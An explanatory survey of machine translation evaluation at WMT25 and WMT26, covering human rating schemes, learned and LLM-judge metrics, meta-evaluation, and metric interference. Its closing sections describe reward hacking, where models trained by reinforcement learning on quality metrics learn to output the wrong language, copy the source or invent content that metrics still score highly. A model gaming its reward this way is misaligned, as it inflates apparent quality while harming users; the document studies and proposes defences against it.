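For WMT26 (2026), the organisers planned to have people rate all the submitted systems except broken ones, instead of using automatic scores to choose which systems people rated. The automatic ranking in 2025 had differed from the human one, most visibly for the system it placed first. Rating every system costs more, so the task announcement described a sampling scheme that gradually shows raters fewer translations from the weaker systems.

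Raters also saw three translations of each document side by side, a method called contrastive ESA. As before, they marked major and minor errors and gave each translation a score out of 100. Zouhar and colleagues, who developed the method, expected that raters would need to read the source only once for several translations, and that spotting an error in one might help them notice the same error in another. They also described what the scores, which move in steps of 5, mean. A translation at 85 or above conveys the complete meaning and needs almost no correction, while one between 45 and 60 is usable only after substantial revision.

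They tested it on 97 English–Japanese passages from WMT25, with nine machine systems and a human translation. The rows below all use the new descriptions and differ only in the number of translations on the screen.

| Translations shown together | Seconds per passage | Average difference between two raters | Score of the human translation | Score of the best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 75.5 | 80.4 |
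| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 81.2 | 86.2 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 81.3 | 83.2 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 81.1 | 82.5 |

Showing three at once took 31% less time and gave the best agreement between raters. Still, two professionals who scored the same translation differed by 17 points on average, nearly the gap between the best and worst of the ten entries. Averages over many passages are far steadier than single scores, so the method can rank systems but is little help in judging any one paragraph.

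The human translation ranked fifth when raters saw it alone and third when they saw three or four versions together, and its gap to the best system shrank from 4.9 points to less than 2. Raters may judge an unusual wording more kindly once they have seen the alternatives, but with 97 passages, the change could also be due to chance. Zouhar and colleagues did find a small but consistent bias that lowered a translation's score when a stronger one appeared on the same screen. Shuffling the systems spreads this effect across them, but a scheme that shows weak systems less often could place some systems beside stronger translations more often than others.

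In the full evaluation, Kanojia and colleagues count 102,060 rated items from 48 systems, with 561,481 marked errors. The human ratings of the team's own entry were uneven. The team had several models translate each document, used automatic metrics to choose a version, and repaired some of the choices with a language model. Where this procedure had kept a translation from one of the leading commercial models, raters placed the entry among the strongest systems. Elsewhere, it scored as much as 17 points below them, although metrics had helped to choose those translations too.

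WMT26 is less useful for judging whether machines match human translators. Ten of its language pairs had no human translation to compare with machine output. For others, the organisers encouraged translators to correct machine output instead of starting from the source text. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic judge that gave these corrected translations an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, and translations written from scratch an average rank of 13.3. Correcting a good draft may produce better translations, but the judge may also score text higher for resembling machine output, and its scores alone can't separate the two explanations.

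### Post-editing time

Correcting machine output is called *post-editing*, and the time it takes is itself a measure of quality. It requires no scale, error categories or reference translation. If editors need two seconds per word for system A and three for system B, A saves more labour on that kind of text. Translation companies care about this saving, and they collect the data during ordinary work.

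In 2022 Translated, a translation company based in Rome, presented editing times as a measure of how fast AI was approaching the *singularity*, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. It argued that translation is among the problems closest to general intelligence. Its chief executive, Marco Trombetti, introduced a measure called Time to Edit, the average time that the company's best-performing translators spend per word checking and correcting machine suggestions. The company said it had analysed more than two billion edits by 136,000 translators. The time had fallen almost linearly, from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to about 2 seconds in 2022. Translated measured progress towards about 1 second per word, its figure for the time needed to check a colleague's translation.

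At that rate, about 0.21 seconds per year, the line would reach 1 second around 2027. Translated sells both machine translation and human post-editing, so it benefits if people believe its product is close to a historic threshold. It also chose the translators, the texts and the measurement method, which outsiders can't easily check. Still, a fall of more than 40% over seven years, in a record of that size, is good evidence that machine suggestions became more useful to these translators.

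Some of the fall could have other causes. Editors get faster with practice and with better software. Clients usually pay them by the word, often at a lower rate than for translation from scratch, so they have a reason to hurry. Editors also finish sooner when they miss errors, as they could with the smooth but wrong text that worried Bar-Hillel. To rule this out, researchers would have to check the quality of the edited translations as well as the speed.

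The step from editing time to general intelligence is weaker still. It relies on the strict reading of "AI-complete", which is about a system that translates *everything* well, whereas Time to Edit is an average. Suppose again that one sentence in 200 depends on knowledge of the world, that sentences average 20 words, and that each of these hard sentences takes the editor an extra minute. The minute is spread over 4,000 words, so it adds 0.015 seconds per word. Translated's line could come within 0.015 seconds per word of its target while the machine still got every one of those sentences wrong.

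## Metrics trained to imitate human raters

BLEU and chrF give low scores to correct translations that are worded differently from the reference, and human ratings cost too much to collect after every change to a system. Learned metrics are a compromise between the two. Developers train a model to predict the ratings that people have already given to translations, mostly in past WMT evaluations. The model can then score thousands of translations quickly, but it also reproduces the raters' mistakes.

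### From text to score

Most learned metrics contain an *encoder*, a neural network that turns text into lists of numbers called *embeddings*. Because the encoder is trained on many languages, texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. "The panel rejected the proposal" can therefore have an embedding close to that of "The committee did not approve the plan", although the two sentences share hardly any words.

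Two metrics at WMT25 use embeddings but are not trained on human ratings. BERTScore pairs each word of the translation with the most similar word of the reference, does the same in the other direction, and combines the similarities into one score. YiSi-1 works similarly but gives rare words more weight.

COMET-22 does learn from ratings. Its encoder produces embeddings of the source s, the translation t and the reference r, and a smaller network turns these into a predicted score f(s, t, r). Training adjusts the model to reduce its average squared distance from the human scores y, a procedure called regression:

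loss = average of (f(s, t, r) − y)²

On a 100-point scale, predicting 60 for a translation that people rated 80 adds 400 to the sum of squared errors, while predicting 75 adds only 25. According to Lavie and colleagues, COMET-22 learned from direct assessments made for WMT between 2017 and 2019 and from one other set of ratings. Some of those assessments came from crowd workers, whose judgments professional translators later contradicted.

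CometKiwi needs no reference. Its encoder takes the source and the translation together, and the model predicts a score from them. This approach, called *quality estimation*, works on new text that nobody has translated yet. A bad reference can't distort CometKiwi's scores, but the model also has no human translation to compare the output with.

Google's MetricX-25 replaces the small encoder with a modified version of Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters. Its developers trained it in two stages on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023, first on standardised direct assessments and then on a mixture of direct assessments and MQM scores. Each training example is labelled with its rating type, so the metric can predict either type.

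GEMBA prompts a general-purpose large language model (LLM) to score a translation, given the source text, without training it on ratings. Researchers call this approach *LLM-as-a-judge*. The version entered at WMT25, GEMBA-v2, uses GPT-4.1 mini and combines ten judgments of each translation.

### Testing a metric against people

To compare metrics, researchers measure how well each one agrees with human ratings of the same translations. They call this *meta-evaluation*. At system level, WMT25 used *soft pairwise accuracy* (SPA). For each pair of translation systems, a permutation test repeatedly swaps the two systems' scores on randomly chosen passages. It then counts how often the shuffled scores give the first system a lead at least as large as its real one. That share is the p-value. A value near 0 means that the first system is clearly ahead, 0.5 that the two are about level, and a value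 near 1 that the second is clearly ahead. Researchers run the test once on the human scores and once on the metric's, and calculate

SPA = average over all pairs of (1 − |p from humans − p from the metric|)

Suppose there are three systems, A, B and C.

| Pair | p-value, humans | p-value, metric | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| A against C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
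| B against C | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

SPA is the average of the last column, 0.86. Ordinary pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs where the metric and the raters pick the same winner, would be 2/3, because the metric puts C slightly ahead of B. SPA subtracts little for this error, since the raters hardly separated B and C either. It subtracts more for the metric's uncertainty about A and B, although the metric picked the right winner there.

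For single passages, WMT25 evaluated metrics by pairwise accuracy with *tie calibration*, from *Ties Matter* by Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023). This measure compares only translations of the same passage, so a metric gains nothing by predicting which passages are hard to translate. Human raters often give two translations the same score, whereas a metric that returns long decimals almost never does. Tie calibration therefore counts two metric scores as equal if they differ by no more than a threshold, chosen to maximize the metric's accuracy.

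| Translation of one passage | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| W | 90 | 0.84 |
| X | 90 | 0.83 |
| Y | 70 | 0.79 |
| Z | 40 | 0.80 |

These four translations form six pairs. Without a threshold, the metric gets four of them right. Its two errors are separating W from X, which the raters tied, and ranking Z above Y. With a threshold of 0.01, W and X count as a tie and the accuracy rises to 5/6. Y and Z also become a tie, which is still wrong.

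### The WMT25 results

Lavie and colleagues compared 48 metrics, including 12 general-purpose language models that the researchers prompted themselves. The table shows a selection, with averages over the 14 language pairs that had reference translations.

| Metric | Type | System level (SPA) | Segment level (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | prompted language model | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | prompted reasoning model, with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
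| Claude 4 | prompted language model | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | prompted language model, ten judgments | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | embedding similarity | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | character overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | embedding similarity | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| MetricX-25 | trained on ratings | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | trained on ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi | trained on ratings, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |
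| Sentinel-cand | trained on ratings, translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel-src | trained on ratings, source only | 0.509 | 0.193 |

Language models evaluated whole systems best, and the three metrics that performed best on single passages were not trained on human ratings. This reversed the pattern of recent years, when metrics trained on such ratings had done well.

The two sentinels are metrics deliberately given limited information, and their scores help to interpret the others. Sentinel-src has only the source text, so it gives every translation of a passage the same score. Its SPA of about 0.51 is what a metric gets if it can't tell systems apart. At segment level it ties every pair, so it is right only where the human raters also gave a tie, which must be about 19% of pairs. Ranking translations at random, without ties, would be right on half of the other 81%, for an accuracy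 of about 0.40. YiSi-1's 0.558 is better than guessing, but not by a wide margin.

Sentinel-cand is given only the translation, so it can't check whether the meaning is right. It still agreed with the raters better than CometKiwi did at both levels, so on these texts there is little sign that CometKiwi usefully compared translations with their sources.

Lavie and colleagues suggest several reasons for the unusual results. The source texts were harder than before, the passages were longer and therefore fewer, and the languages and translation quality varied more. The trained metrics also scored some translation systems that developers had tuned on those metrics. Replacing SPA with ordinary pairwise accuracy hardly changed the system-level ranking, so the choice of SPA isn't the cause.

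Part of the language models' weakness on single passages may come from ties. Claude 4's 0.352 is below what random ranking would achieve, even though Claude is one of the best judges of whole systems. This would make sense if Claude often gave several translations the same round number. Tie calibration, which can turn small differences into ties, can't break existing ones. GEMBA-v2, which combines ten judgments and so can produce finer scores, did better on single passages than GPT-4.1, although it uses a smaller model.

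The quality of the references mattered too. In five language pairs, raters put the human reference alone in the top cluster, and in three others they placed it well down the ranking. In the three pairs with poor references, average SPA was 0.163 lower for YiSi-1 and 0.152 lower for chrF. Several language models that did not use the reference scored higher in those pairs. This is what one would expect of metrics that compare a translation with a reference, although eight language pairs are few and they differ in other ways.

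The organisers also recalculated how far one system must lead another on a metric for 80% confidence that human ratings of the two would differ significantly. The required lead was 0.017 for COMET-22, 2.1 points for GEMBA-v2 and 3.0 points for BLEU. As with BLEU in 2024, a much smaller lead was enough for a significant difference in the metric's own scores. For COMET-22, it was 0.0041.

### Adequacy, fluency and the choice of systems

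A metric's rank also depends on which translation systems are in the test. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, divide MQM errors into adequacy errors and fluency errors, and describe the balance between the two with

β = Var(adequacy) / (Var(adequacy) + Var(fluency))

where each variance is taken over the systems' average scores. Suppose that three systems lose 2, 6 and 10 points for adequacy and 5, 4 and 3 for fluency. The variances are 10.7 and 0.67, so β is 0.94. The totals are 7, 10 and 13, and the overall human ranking is the same as the ranking for adequacy. A metric that measured fluency perfectly and nothing else would get all three pairs wrong. If the systems had differed more in fluency than in adequacy, the same metric might have come first.

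Shayegh and Kazemi gave some systems more weight than others to reach a chosen β, while keeping the weights as equal as possible. They then compared versions of MetricX with versions of xCOMET, a relative of COMET that also marks errors. The metrics' ranking changed repeatedly as β varied on Chinese–English data from 2023, but stayed much the same on English–German data from 2024. They picked the two datasets to illustrate this contrast, so the results don't show how often rankings change. Removing systems at random also changed the rankings even when β stayed fixed, so the balance between adequacy and fluency is only one source of the instability.

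### How much human rating a metric can save

A metric doesn't have to replace human raters to be useful. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, combine a small number of human ratings with metric scores for many more passages. Suppose a metric puts system A 4 points ahead of system B on 800 unrated passages. On another 100 passages, people put A ahead by 1 point and the metric puts it ahead by 3. The metric exaggerates A's lead by 2 points on the passages where one can check, so the corrected estimate is 4 − 2 = 2 points. In general,

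estimate = λ × metric's lead on unrated passages + (human lead − λ × metric's lead) on rated passages

Evaluators can lower the weight λ when the metric predicts human ratings poorly. For a fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the metric is biased.

The share of human ratings saved depends on r, the correlation across passages between the human score differences and the metric's. With many more unrated passages than rated ones, that share is about r². A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the ratings, and saving 40% takes a correlation of about 0.63. A correlation of −0.5 also saves a quarter, because a consistent error can be corrected once people have rated enough passages to measure it.

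In tests on six WMT datasets, Gao and colleagues also calculated 95% confidence intervals from GEMBA's scores alone. These should contain the true difference 95% of the time, but did so only about 30% of the time. The large number of scores made the intervals narrow, but bias in the scores shifted them away from the true difference. Combining GEMBA's scores with human ratings brought the figure close to 95%, with narrower intervals than human ratings alone would give. This method doesn't account for disagreement between human raters, and with few ratings, one version of the significance test could produce too many false positives.

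### Changes at WMT26

For WMT (2026), the organisers changed the human standard that metrics had to predict to contrastive ESA scores. The references were post-edited machine output or synthetic text instead of independent human translations. A metric that uses such references may favour systems similar to the one that produced them.

According to *Hy-MT3*, the official segment-level measure became the correlation between differences in human scores and differences in metric scores. This takes the size of a difference into account, so giving many ties should lower a metric's result less than it did in 2025. SPA remained the measure for whole systems. A new task tested whether metrics could identify error-free translations, which people could publish without checking.

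The new standard was a problem in *Pterodactyl*, where Garland and Berger (2026) built a cheap judge by prompting GPT-5.4. They had to choose a cut-off score for calling a translation error-free, but had little contrastive data to set it with. They chose prompts for which a small change in the cut-off made little difference. They tested on rated data for only two language pairs, and made up for a lack of Northern Sámi data by inserting random errors into existing text.

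Judging translations well may not require a large commercial model. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues prompted open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters to give a score, mark errors and suggest corrections in one pass. They report that the models' scores correlated better with human judgments at the system level than those of traditional neural metrics and fine-tuned models. This matters to anyone who can't send confidential documents to an outside company.

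### Errors the metrics miss

Average agreement can hide failures on particular kinds of text. WMT therefore invites researchers to submit *challenge sets*, collections of examples designed to expose such failures. Lavie and colleagues summarise four from 2025.

CoDrift contains 3,326 examples in which a translation starts faithfully and then continues with fluent but irrelevant text. Language models generated the continuations, which vary in length and in how closely they keep to the topic. Metrics such as CometKiwi and MetricX often gave these translations high scores. The examples are artificial, but language models do sometimes add material when they translate.

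GAMBIT+ tests metrics for gender bias. Its source texts, in English, Turkish and Finnish, mention an occupation without giving the person's gender. Each has a masculine and a feminine translation that are otherwise identical, so a fair metric should score them almost equally. Every metric tested showed a statistically significant difference between the two scores. Most scored masculine versions higher overall, but often scored feminine ones higher for nurses, midwives and cleaners. The average gap was under 4% for some metrics, over 70% for rankedCOMET and over 100% for UvA-MT, which scores a translation by the probability that a language model assigns to its words. Some of that range may come from differences in how the metrics scale their scores, since rankedCOMET is COMET-22 with its scores converted to ranks.

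MSLC25, a much smaller set, includes empty translations and text in the wrong language, and some metrics gave these unexpected scores. The main WMT25 test had similar problems. Some systems produced standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, or Serbian in Latin instead of Cyrillic script. Lavie and colleagues measured how well each metric identified translations that a rater had scored below 10 out of 100. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a metric finds most of the bad translations and raises few false alarms. For Serbian, a second human rater reached 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, COMET-22 42% and GEMBA-v2 29%. For Egyptian Arabic, GEMBA-v2 reached 76%, but so did sentinel-src, which has no access to the translation. Bad translations were evidently so common in the Egyptian Arabic data that a metric could reach 76% without detecting anything.

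The fourth set, SSA-MTE, has 12,768 human ratings of translations in 11 language pairs involving African languages. For most metrics, the rank correlation with the ratings was below 0.4, and for Portuguese–Emakhuwa it fell to about 0.1. The strongest trained metric, MetricX-25, did about as well as chrF. Training on human ratings seems to help little in languages that have hardly any ratings.

### Slang on social media

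*When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious failure on posts from a Chinese social platform. In one example, a user asks how many *mǐ* something cost. The word normally means "metre", but here it is slang for money. xCOMET still gave the mistranslation "how many meters of this did you buy?" a score of 0.880.

The study used 1,444 Chinese–English pairs, translated by several language models. People scored them from 0 to 3 for accuracy, cultural appropriateness and format, and the sample was balanced across the four scores. The table compares error-free translations to those with severe errors.

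| Translations | Human raters (0 to 3) | CometKiwi | xCOMET | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 2.326 | 0.532 | 0.568 | 0.573 |
| Severe errors | 0.287 | 0.569 | 0.743 | 0.622 |
| Change | −87.7% | +7.0% | +30.8% | +8.6% |

All three metrics gave higher average scores to the translations with severe errors. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to literal translation, which follows the source closely but can miss what a slang expression means. Over the whole sample, however, only BERTScore correlated negatively with the human scores, at −0.12. CometKiwi's correlation was weakly positive, at 0.21, and xCOMET's was 0.06.

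The sample was built around slang, coded spellings and in-jokes, and half of its translations had one of the two lowest scores, so it is weak evidence of how these metrics perform on news, manuals or even everyday posts. The two groups of texts may also have differed in ways other than translation quality. Still, a metric that scores bad translations above good ones is unsafe for choosing translations of this kind of text.

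Qiu and colleagues, who were promoting a rival metric, trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, as a judge on 13,128 similar examples. Its agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.370, compared with 0.338 for GPT-5.5 and 0.438 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The commercial models had seen only a few examples, so the comparison favours the trained judge. The trained judge matched the exact human score only 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

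Another experiment suggests that the judges lacked knowledge of the slang. When Qiu and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen3-8B short notes on the expressions in each post, its exact matches rose from 31.6% to 44.4%. As with Bar-Hillel's pen, the meaning depends on a fact that isn't in the sentence. But the model that wrote such notes for the training examples had access to the human scores. If the test notes were written in the same way, they may have hinted at the right score as well as explaining the slang.

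## What happened when translation systems were trained on the metrics

Besides checking a finished system with a metric, developers can use the metric to select which translation the system outputs, or train the system to produce translations that score well on it. Both methods often improve the translations, but the metric is then no longer an independent check on the system.

### Three ways to optimise a metric

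In *reranking*, the model produces several candidate translations of a passage, a quality estimation metric such as CometKiwi scores each one, and the system outputs the one with the highest score. This is the best-of-100 choice from the first section, repeated for every passage.

*Minimum Bayes risk* (MBR) decoding also starts from a pool of candidates, but it can use a metric that needs a reference. No reference exists for new text, so each candidate is compared with the others as if they were references:

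score of candidate h = average of M(x, h, r) over the other candidates r

where M is the metric and x the source. Suppose the pool contains A, "The committee did not approve the plan", B, "The panel rejected the plan", and C, "The committee approved the plan". If the metric gives 0.9 for A and B, 0.6 for A and C, and 0.5 for B and C, the averages are 0.75, 0.70 and 0.55, and the system outputs A. The method tends to avoid mistakes that only one candidate makes. If most of the pool had left out "not", it would probably have chosen a translation with the opposite meaning.

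*Reinforcement learning* changes the model itself, with the metric's score as the reward. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model translate the same passage several times and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four translations receive rewards of −2, −4, −4 and −6, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first translation more likely and the last one less likely, then continues with other passages.

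Reranking and MBR can only choose from what the model already produces. Reinforcement learning can gradually make the model produce text it almost never produced before, including text that exploits a flaw in the metric. Raising the score without doing the task better is called *reward hacking*.

### AutoRank at WMT25

The WMT25 organisers combined five automatic scores into a ranking called AutoRank. Two came from GEMBA, with GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A as judges. The others came from MetricX and XCOMET, which used the references, and CometKiwi, which did not. The organisers first put each metric's system averages on a common scale:

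z = (system's score − median score) / (highest score − 25th percentile)

Using the 25th percentile instead of the lowest score prevents one terrible system from squeezing all the others together. They then averaged the five z-values for each system and stretched the result so that the best of N systems gets 1 and the worst gets N:

AutoRank = 1 + (N − 1) × (best average − system's average) / (best average − worst average)

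The English–Egyptian Arabic scores in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* show how this works. Shy-hunyuan-MT is a 7-billion-parameter model from Tencent.

| Metric | Shy-hunyuan-MT, score | GPT-4.1, score | Shy-hunyuan-MT, z | GPT-4.1, z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.534 | 0.80 | −0.14 |
| XCOMET | 0.388 | 0.265 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| MetricX (0 is best) | −5.7 | −7.8 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
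| GEMBA with Command A | 76.3 | 78.4 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| GEMBA with GPT-4.1 | 75.0 | 84.1 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Average | | | 0.62 | 0.27 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best average of the 37 systems, 0.62, and therefore an AutoRank of 1.0. The worst system averaged −1.68. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.27, so its AutoRank was 1 + 36 × (0.62 − 0.27) / (0.62 + 1.68), or about 6.5. It became 6.7 in the final report.

Human raters gave GPT-4.1 77.0 out of 100 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 3.2.

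Both GEMBA judges had put GPT-4.1 ahead, but the three trained metrics outweighed them. One judge was GPT-4.1 scoring its own translations, though the other, Command A, also put it ahead. Still, GEMBA had hardly detected the problem, since both judges gave Shy-hunyuan-MT at least 75.

### How Shy-hunyuan-MT did with human raters

Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best AutoRank in every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. In the human evaluation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, reaching the top cluster in 14 of 16 pairs. The table gives results for six pairs in which Shy-hunyuan-MT had an AutoRank of 1.0. A range such as 2–4 means the ratings don't clearly separate the entries in those places, and the human translation counts as an entry.

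| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human score | Place | Gemini 2.5 Pro, human score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 88.2 | 2–4 | 83.8 | 6–11 |
| English–Korean (MQM, 0 is best) | −2.5 | 1–3 | −2.7 | 1–3 |
| English–Italian | 78.7 | 1–4 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| English–Icelandic | 63.2 | 5 | 77.6 | 2 |
| English–Japanese | 79.9 | 8–12 | 85.8 | 2–4 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 11–16 | 60.6 | 4 |

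Kocmi and colleagues tentatively attribute the gap between the automatic and human rankings to training on similar metrics. Tencent had trained its system using GRPO, with rewards from XCOMET-XXL and from GEMBA, which used the language model DeepSeek V3 as judge. AutoRank included a smaller version of XCOMET and the same GEMBA method with different judges. The organisers had included GEMBA partly to reduce the advantage of systems that rerank their output with trained metrics, but some participants had used GEMBA itself as a reward.

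Random error can't explain the automatic results, because it would hardly have favored the same system in so many language pairs. Kocmi and colleagues also found that other systems did better on AutoRank than with human raters, and that at least some of these had used metrics in training or reranking. But nobody compared Shy-hunyuan-MT with a copy trained without the metrics, so the explanation remains untested. The results also don't show that this training made the translations worse. Human raters placed Shy-hunyuan-MT second for Russian and Czech. In ten language pairs, it was also the best *constrained* system, meaning one with at most 20 billion parameters and openly released weights.

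The Egyptian Arabic results have another explanation. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian dialect. Quality estimation metrics are likely to miss this because they usually have no information about which language the translation should be in. Raters also gave scores below 4 to several systems that the organisers had collected themselves, including the online service ONLINE-B (1.7) and Cohere's AyaExpanse-8B (2.0). The AutoRanks of these two systems, 6.5 and 9.9, were unremarkable.

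The dialect problem therefore probably explains the score of 3.2, and training on the metrics may explain the first place on AutoRank. Human scores and AutoRank also ranked two versions of another model in opposite orders. Human raters gave Command A 74.0 and CommandA-WMT, a version entered in the competition, only 34.6, but CommandA-WMT had the better AutoRank, 4.1 compared with 8.6. These figures don't show whether metrics contributed to the difference.

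Japanese and Icelandic are better evidence for the organisers' explanation, since Kocmi and colleagues report no similar confusion of languages there and Shy-hunyuan-MT still fell well behind Gemini. Bhojpuri also fits the explanation. Its AutoRank used only chrF++, which was not among Tencent's reported rewards. Shy-hunyuan-MT had an AutoRank of 11.5 there and the lowest human score of the 19 rated entries. But AutoRank for Maasai also used only chrF++, and Shy-hunyuan-MT came first by AutoRank, with a human score of 4.8 against 9.8 for the best system.

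### Metric interference

Something similar had happened a year earlier at WMT24, where Unbabel entered Tower-v2, a system that used COMET for MBR decoding. It came first in all 11 language pairs on the automatic ranking, but not with human raters. The automatic ranking combined MetricX and CometKiwi, so the system had an advantage on metrics it had not directly optimised.

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem *metric interference*, meaning the use of the same or related metrics both to develop a system and to evaluate it. The researchers, themselves from Unbabel, had Tower-v2-7B produce 20 candidate translations of each passage in the WMT23 test and used MBR with different metrics to choose among them. The baseline was *greedy* decoding, which builds a single translation by choosing the most probable next word each time. BLEURT is another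 metric trained on human ratings. The results below are for English–Chinese, where the effect was strongest.

| How the system chose its translation | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 |

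MBR with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points. According to the thresholds in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, people would prefer the system with a lead of that size more than 90% of the time if the systems had been developed without the metric. Pombal and colleagues warn that this figure is probably too optimistic here. chrF fell by 3.5 points, but it is known to handle rewording poorly, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the translations got worse.

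The researchers compared two kinds of gain to separate real improvement from interference. When they replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one, COMET and chrF changed in the same direction on more than 70% of passages. When they kept the small model and added MBR with COMET, the two metrics changed in the same direction on around 63% of passages, and on roughly a third COMET rose while chrF fell. MBR with BLEURT had a similar but weaker effect on COMET scores.

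Human ratings from WMT24 showed the same distortion. Pombal and colleagues compared translations from GPT-4 and Tower-v2 with those of four systems that had not used COMET. Differences in COMET scores matched differences in human scores less closely for Tower-v2 than for GPT-4. Earlier studies found that people prefer MBR translations to greedy ones, so MBR probably does improve translations, but by less than the metric suggests.

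Language models used as judges caused the same problem. In Chinese–English translation, MBR with Prometheus 2 as the judge raised its average score from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99.

Interference was milder when metrics were used only to select training data. The researchers trained copies of a small model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 translations from a pool of 10 million, chosen at random or by one of three metrics. Most metrics, including BLEU and chrF, scored the models trained on selected data above the one trained on the random sample, which suggests the selection helped. But it was harder to tell which metric had made the best selection, because each tended to give its highest score to the model trained on its own.

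### Correcting the score

Many developers deal with interference by optimising one metric and reporting another. This works only if the two metrics don't share errors, and learned metrics often do because their training data is similar. To avoid relying on a single replacement metric, Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. They collect translations that COMET did not help to choose, and train a model to predict each one's COMET score from its scores on several other metrics. They then use this model to predict COMET scores for translations that COMET did help to choose. If such a translation has a high COMET score but only middling scores on the other metrics, the predicted COMET score will usually be lower than the actual one.

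They tested the correction on the WMT24 entries, using soft pairwise accuracy on the pairs that included Tower-v2.

| Method | All rivals | Strong rivals only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| AutoRank, built from four metrics | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

Across all rival systems, MintAdjust performed practically the same as uncorrected COMET. Its advantage was larger, though still small, against the strongest systems. Switching to MetricX or averaging several metrics gave slightly worse results than keeping the metric Tower-v2 had optimised.

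A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.8656 over all rivals. It was the best of many variants tried on this data, so some of its lead may be due to chance. The correction also requires an evaluator to know which metric a developer used, and commercial developers may not disclose this.

### Reward hacking in low-resource languages

Reinforcement learning with a quality estimation metric is attractive for languages that have few translations, because it needs only text in the source language. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Carnegie Mellon University, describes what can go wrong and proposes a reward called WALAR.

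The paper gives several bad Chinese translations of an English sentence about making gymnastics safe for athletes. MetricX scores run from −25, the worst, to 0.

| Output | MetricX |
|---|---|
| A fluent translation into Korean instead of Chinese | −2.36 |
| A near-copy of the English sentence | −3.08 |
| A Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes no longer having to worry about safety | −2.05 |
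| A Chinese translation given twice, with a label in between | −2.91 |

All four scores are close to the top of the scale, and XCOMET gave the Korean translation 97.90 out of 100. An ordinary translation model would rarely make some of these mistakes, so overlooking them does little harm when the metric is used only for evaluation. Training on the metric can make them more common. If one of eight outputs happens to copy the source and gets the highest reward, GRPO makes copying more likely, and the next group may contain two copies. Liu and colleagues report that in some languages, models trained on these rewards ended up simply repeating the input.

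Different metrics have different flaws. When Kocmi and colleagues tested CometKiwi-XL on copied text at WMT25, it gave the untranslated source an average score of 0.23 and the reference translation 0.55. The score fell as they replaced more of the reference with source text. Developers therefore have to look for flaws in the particular metric they use as a reward.

WALAR adds two checks to MetricX. A language identification program tests whether the output is in the requested language. A second program pairs words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. If the source has m words, the translation n words, and the program finds a pairs, then

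precision P = a / n

recall R = a / m

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Added text lowers precision, and omissions lower recall. The complete reward is −25 if the output is in the wrong language. Otherwise it is

reward = MetricX score + 20 × F1

Another program first masks any words in a different language from the rest of the output. Without this masking, a model could improve its word alignment by copying words from the source.

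Suppose that a ten-word sentence has a faithful ten-word translation in which nine words pair up, and that another version adds five invented words.

| Translation | MetricX | F1 | WALAR reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | −3 | 0.90 | 15.0 |
| With five invented words | −2 | 0.72 | 12.4 |
| In the wrong language | −2 | not used | −25 |

Training with WALAR favours the faithful translation, whereas training with MetricX alone would favour the invented words or the wrong language. However, an idiomatic translation may have few words that pair up neatly with the source, so WALAR could introduce a bias towards literal translation, which had caused metric errors on Chinese slang.

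Liu and colleagues trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They took news sentences in 22 source languages and chose translation directions in which the models did neither very well nor very badly, with 250 sentences for each. The test covered 1,414 directions, with seven languages as source or target. They report that their model beat LLaMAX, a strong open model, by a large margin and also improved in directions it had not been trained on.

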